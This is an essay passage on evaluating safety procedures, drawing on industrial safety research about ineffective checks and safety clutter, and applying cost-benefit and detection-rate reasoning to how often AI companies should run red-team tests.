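Finding a fault helps only if someone acts on it. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) studied safety work that gives people more confidence than its evidence justifies, using four cases: battery fires on the Boeing 787, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster and an Australian home insulation programme. In all four, senior managers had expressed concern about safety and asked for reassurance, and their organisations had provided it.

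The Deepwater Horizon case shows that a test can work without protecting anyone. Pressure tests on the oil well gave abnormal readings, but the team invented a "bladder effect" to explain them, so the results did not change its view of the well. If the tests had been more frequent, the team would probably have explained away those results too.

Rae and Alexander list warning signs that a manager can look for before any accident. One is that the organisation calls a safety check "successful" when it finds no problems. Another is that the check takes place when no time or money remains to fix anything. Rae and Alexander believe these conditions are common, but they can't say how often the conditions are harmless because they chose cases that had ended badly. They suggest studying ordinary operations too, by asking how often safety work leads to significant changes in a design or in how people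 work.

A test that rarely leads to changes may still be useful, since a good test of a sound system changes nothing. Before each run, staff can write down which results would delay a release or force a repair, and who would decide. If nobody can name such a result, the test is unlikely to prevent harm, however good it is at finding faults. Managers can also report a planted fault as though it were real and see how far the report gets. One senior person should know about the exercise so that it doesn't cause a costly delay.

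*Safety clutter and what to do about it* (Provan, 2020), a talk for Queensland's workplace safety regulator, describes a mine whose managers were proud that workers filled in hundreds of risk-assessment cards a day. Provan and the company went through a month's cards, about 8,000, and found two that named a hazard. One worker had written both, on consecutive days, about a broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so he did it and ticked the boxes as usual.

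Completion at this mine was nearly perfect. The yield of two was low, but that could have meant the site was safe. Provan had to ask the worker what happened next to learn that two correct reports had not led anyone to fix the machine.

### Taking a procedure away to see what changes

The best test of a procedure is to compare what happens with and without it. *Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022) did this with the "Take 5", a card on which workers list hazards and precautions before starting a task. The study covered about 80 workers on an Australian construction project. After three months of observation, site managers enforced the cards, made them optional, banned them and then made them optional again. Workers completed an average of 101 cards a day under enforcement and 8.7 in the first optional period. Managers reported no completed cards during the ban, although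 the researchers saw or heard of two cases.

Injuries at a single site are usually too rare to show an effect, so the researchers looked for the behaviour the cards were supposed to encourage, such as checking equipment and watching out for colleagues. They found no evidence that the cards improved planning or made workers more careful. Many workers had filled in their cards before they reached the work site, and some cards in the canteen had future dates.

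The trial covered only one site, where the work changed as construction progressed, and the managers did not randomize the order of the periods. Havinga and colleagues also conclude that the cards don't educate workers, but the trial was too short to test this directly. It still provides much better evidence than a count of completed cards, which would have made the enforcement period look like a great success.

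Many workers supported the cards while seeing no benefit in their own work. They thought the cards helped novices or people in riskier jobs, but workers in those jobs did not find them helpful either. Havinga and colleagues call this the "Not for Me" effect. Provan recommends asking three questions about any safety activity: what it contributes, what evidence gives people confidence in that contribution, and whether everyone involved agrees. The effect creates a problem for the third question, because a whole organisation could agree that a test is useful when everyone assumes it helps somebody else. It would be more revealing to ask people when the test last changed something in their own work.

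There is less evidence about permanent removal. Provan says that in controlled experiments, workers took more precautions on their own initiative after companies removed burdensome safety tasks, and complied better with the remaining rules. He gave no figures in the talk, and he has a commercial interest because he founded a safety consultancy. Lim, Lingard and colleagues write in *Decluttering Safety* (2025) that the consequences of removing supposedly useless practices remain untested. Havinga and colleagues' trial provides some evidence about the effects on behaviour, but it does not show what happens to injuries.

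An AI company could test whether a procedure works while introducing it. Suppose it has 12 product teams and wants all of them to run quarterly red-team tests. It could start three teams each quarter, in random order, and have an independent group give all 12 teams the same thorough test at the end of each quarter. If the procedure works, the teams that have started should have fewer faults left than those still waiting. With 12 teams, this comparison would detect only a large effect, but the thorough tests would be the main added cost.

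A developer with one main model can't divide its products in this way, but it can vary which parts of its test it runs. If it has eight groups of attacks, it could leave out two at random each quarter, always keeping those aimed at the worst harms, and run all eight at the end of the year. It would then see how many faults had lasted longer because of the omissions, and whether any had mattered.

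### Whether another control finds the same faults

A useful check can become redundant when a company adopts a better method. One of the 18 people Lim and colleagues interviewed described a company that still required a journey form after it had begun to track its vehicles in real time. The form added little once staff could see where every vehicle was and contact the people in it. A quarterly test for broken filters may also become redundant if a company introduces a daily one.

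Staff can estimate the overlap between controls from their records. Suppose that over two years a scheduled test finds 12 faults, other controls such as monitoring and user reports find 20, and 8 faults appear on both lists. The scheduled test found 8 of the 20 faults that the others found, so its estimated detection probability is 0.4. If the two sources are independent, the estimated total number of faults is

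12 × 20 ÷ 8 = 30

The two sources together found 24 faults, which leaves about six that nobody has found. The scheduled test found only four that the other source missed, and those four are the best measure of what it adds. Any of the eight faults that both sources found also counts partly toward the test's value if the test found it much earlier.

When sources tend to find the same easy faults, the estimated detection probability is too high and the estimated number of undiscovered faults is too low. Also, once developers fix a fault, no other control can find it, so testers need to keep a copy of the old version and try the other controls on it.

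### Weighing a run against its cost

Once a company has estimates of how well a procedure works, it can use a simple rule to decide whether the next run is worthwhile. It should keep the run if

p × d × a × L > C + q × H

The left side is the expected benefit. p is the chance that the system has a fault no other check would catch in time, d is the chance that the procedure detects it, a is the chance that someone acts effectively on the finding, and L is the loss this action avoids. On the right side, C is the cost of the run, including staff time and delay, q is the chance that the run itself causes harm, and H is the size of that harm.

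With invented numbers, let p be 0.05, d 0.5, a 0.8 and L $20 million. Let the run cost $150,000 and have a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm. Then

benefit = 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $20 million = $400,000

cost = $150,000 + 0.01 × $10 million = $250,000

The run is worth keeping, but it wouldn't be in its present form if the detection probability were below about 0.31. At 0.2, for example, the benefit falls to $160,000. The AuditBench agent would exceed the 0.31 threshold with conversation alone, at 35.5 percent, but not at its average rate on the hardest models.

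A clean record is also weak grounds for ending a test. In the example, at a detection probability of 0.5, each run has a 2.5 percent chance of finding a fault that nothing else would catch, so 12 runs would find none about 74 percent of the time. At 0.2, they would find none about 89 percent of the time. A clean year therefore does little to show whether a run is worth $400,000 or $160,000, but testing with ten planted faults usually would.

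The rule can also help decide how often to run the procedure. If the chance that such a fault has appeared since the last quarterly run is 0.05, the chance for a monthly run is about 0.017, because less time has passed. The benefit of each run then falls to about $133,000, while its cost stays the same. Finding faults sooner may avoid more of the damage, but L would have to rise to about $37.5 million to justify monthly runs.

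Several of these quantities are hard to estimate, and a catastrophic loss makes the rule very sensitive to guesses. Suppose the loss is $20 billion instead of $20 million. If the chance of such a fault is one in 100,000, the benefit is $80,000 and the run fails the rule. If it is one in 1,000, the benefit is $8 million and the run passes easily. A company with no record of such faults has little basis for choosing between those two probabilities, so it could justify either decision.

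For such dangers, a company could follow the aviation planners and require checks that reduce the risk to an acceptable level, without asking whether each one pays for itself. Measuring detection would still help it choose between tests. If two tests look for the same faults and cost the same, p and L are the same for both, so the company can choose the one with the higher d × a without guessing the chance of a catastrophe.

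Companies also have to count losses that other people would bear. OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face, which had nothing to gain from it. A company that leaves outsiders out of H will run too many dangerous tests. It will also run too few useful tests if it leaves users out of L. The rule also omits the value of keeping staff in practice and discouraging carelessness. A manager who wants to count these benefits should add an explicit amount for them, so that others can question it.

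### The best case for a fixed date

A fixed date prompts people to look for changes that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's missing filters were one such change, but a scheduled check would have found them only if it had covered the contractors' platforms.

A fixed date is also hard to postpone quietly. Rae and Alexander found that when people have little time or money to fix new problems, or would be embarrassed to find them, they put their effort into supporting what they already believe. A manager under such pressure has a reason to decide that the latest change to a model is too small to require a test. Outsiders may never learn of that decision, but anyone who knows the schedule can see that a date was missed.

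A company should commit to a date for a safety test while leaving the release date open to change. In the Australian home insulation programme, officials and consultants treated the starting date of 1 July 2009 as non-negotiable, which discouraged them from raising problems that would require changes. An AI company creates the same pressure if it schedules a test for the week before a launch that cannot be moved. It should test early enough to fix the problems it finds, and be willing to delay the launch if the result is bad.

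These arguments support having some scheduled check, but not any particular interval or an extensive test. A developer that already tests after every known change may need only a short scheduled run that focuses on things that could change unnoticed, such as which filters are switched on.

### Keep, change or retire

Poor results don't always mean that a procedure should end. The right response depends on why it isn't working.

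| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| The procedure finds faults that other controls miss, and people repair them | Keep it |
| It misses many planted faults | Change its content before running it more often |
| It finds faults well, but too late to prevent much harm | Shorten the interval |
| It finds faults well, but few arise between runs | Lengthen the interval |
| Nearly all faults follow changes that staff know about | Test after each change, with an occasional scheduled run |
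| It finds real faults, but nobody acts on them | Give someone the authority and money to act |
| Other controls find the same faults as early, or an improved version still fails the cost rule | Retire it for a trial period |

Retiring a procedure is the hardest step, so safety clutter builds up, such as forms that nobody reads after workers complete them. Lim and colleagues trace the term "safety clutter" to Rae and colleagues, who used it in 2018. AIHS reports that obsolete practices persist out of habit and that organisations find requirements much harder to remove than to add.

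Fear helps keep ineffective procedures in place. Provan says that when he asks people what stops them from removing a practice they know is ineffective, about two-thirds mention legal liability and about a third worry about taking away something that protects workers. He thinks the legal fear is exaggerated, because an unused procedure can help a prosecutor show that a company ignored its own rules. But he isn't a lawyer, and an AI developer may have promised the procedure in a published safety framework or be legally required to follow it. In that case, the developer has to change the commitment openly before it stops the work.

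A procedure that seems useless sometimes protects people. Managers at a mine in Papua New Guinea told Provan that their risk-assessment cards were useless because they had to be in English, which the workers didn't speak. But he found that supervisors sat down with groups of 10 or 12 workers, asked each of them about the job and wrote the answers on the cards. Provan called it the best pre-work discussion he had seen in 20 years. He believes it was central to the mine's record of several years without injuries, though a single site can't prove this. Before ending a procedure, someone should watch how people use it.

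A trial period limits the damage if retiring a procedure turns out to be a mistake, but a trial in which no fault appears is weak evidence that the procedure was unnecessary. In the example with invented numbers, a fault that only the retired test would catch has a 5 percent chance of appearing each quarter. Even if the test was valuable, the company would have about an 81 percent chance of going a year without such a fault. It should therefore plant faults during the trial to check whether the remaining controls catch them, and run the retired test once more at the end.

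Before the trial starts, the company should write down:

- the harm that the procedure was meant to prevent, and why it no longer seems to help
- which remaining controls cover that harm, and how many planted faults they found
- how long the trial will last, and who will review it
- which results would bring the procedure back

The company should bring the retired procedure back if the remaining controls miss a serious planted fault, or if the final run of the retired test finds a real fault that nothing else found. It should also do so if it adopts a new kind of model or tool on which nobody has tested the remaining controls. It needs to keep the test software working and retain at least one person who knows how to run it, or it may be unable to restart the procedure in time.

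Companies could make procedures easier to retire by giving each new one an end date, after which it stops unless someone renews it with evidence that it works. This would shift the burden of proof from those who want to remove a procedure to those who want to keep it. But a useful test could lapse because a busy manager forgot to renew it, so it would be safer to continue tests for catastrophic failures until a named executive signs a decision to stop them.
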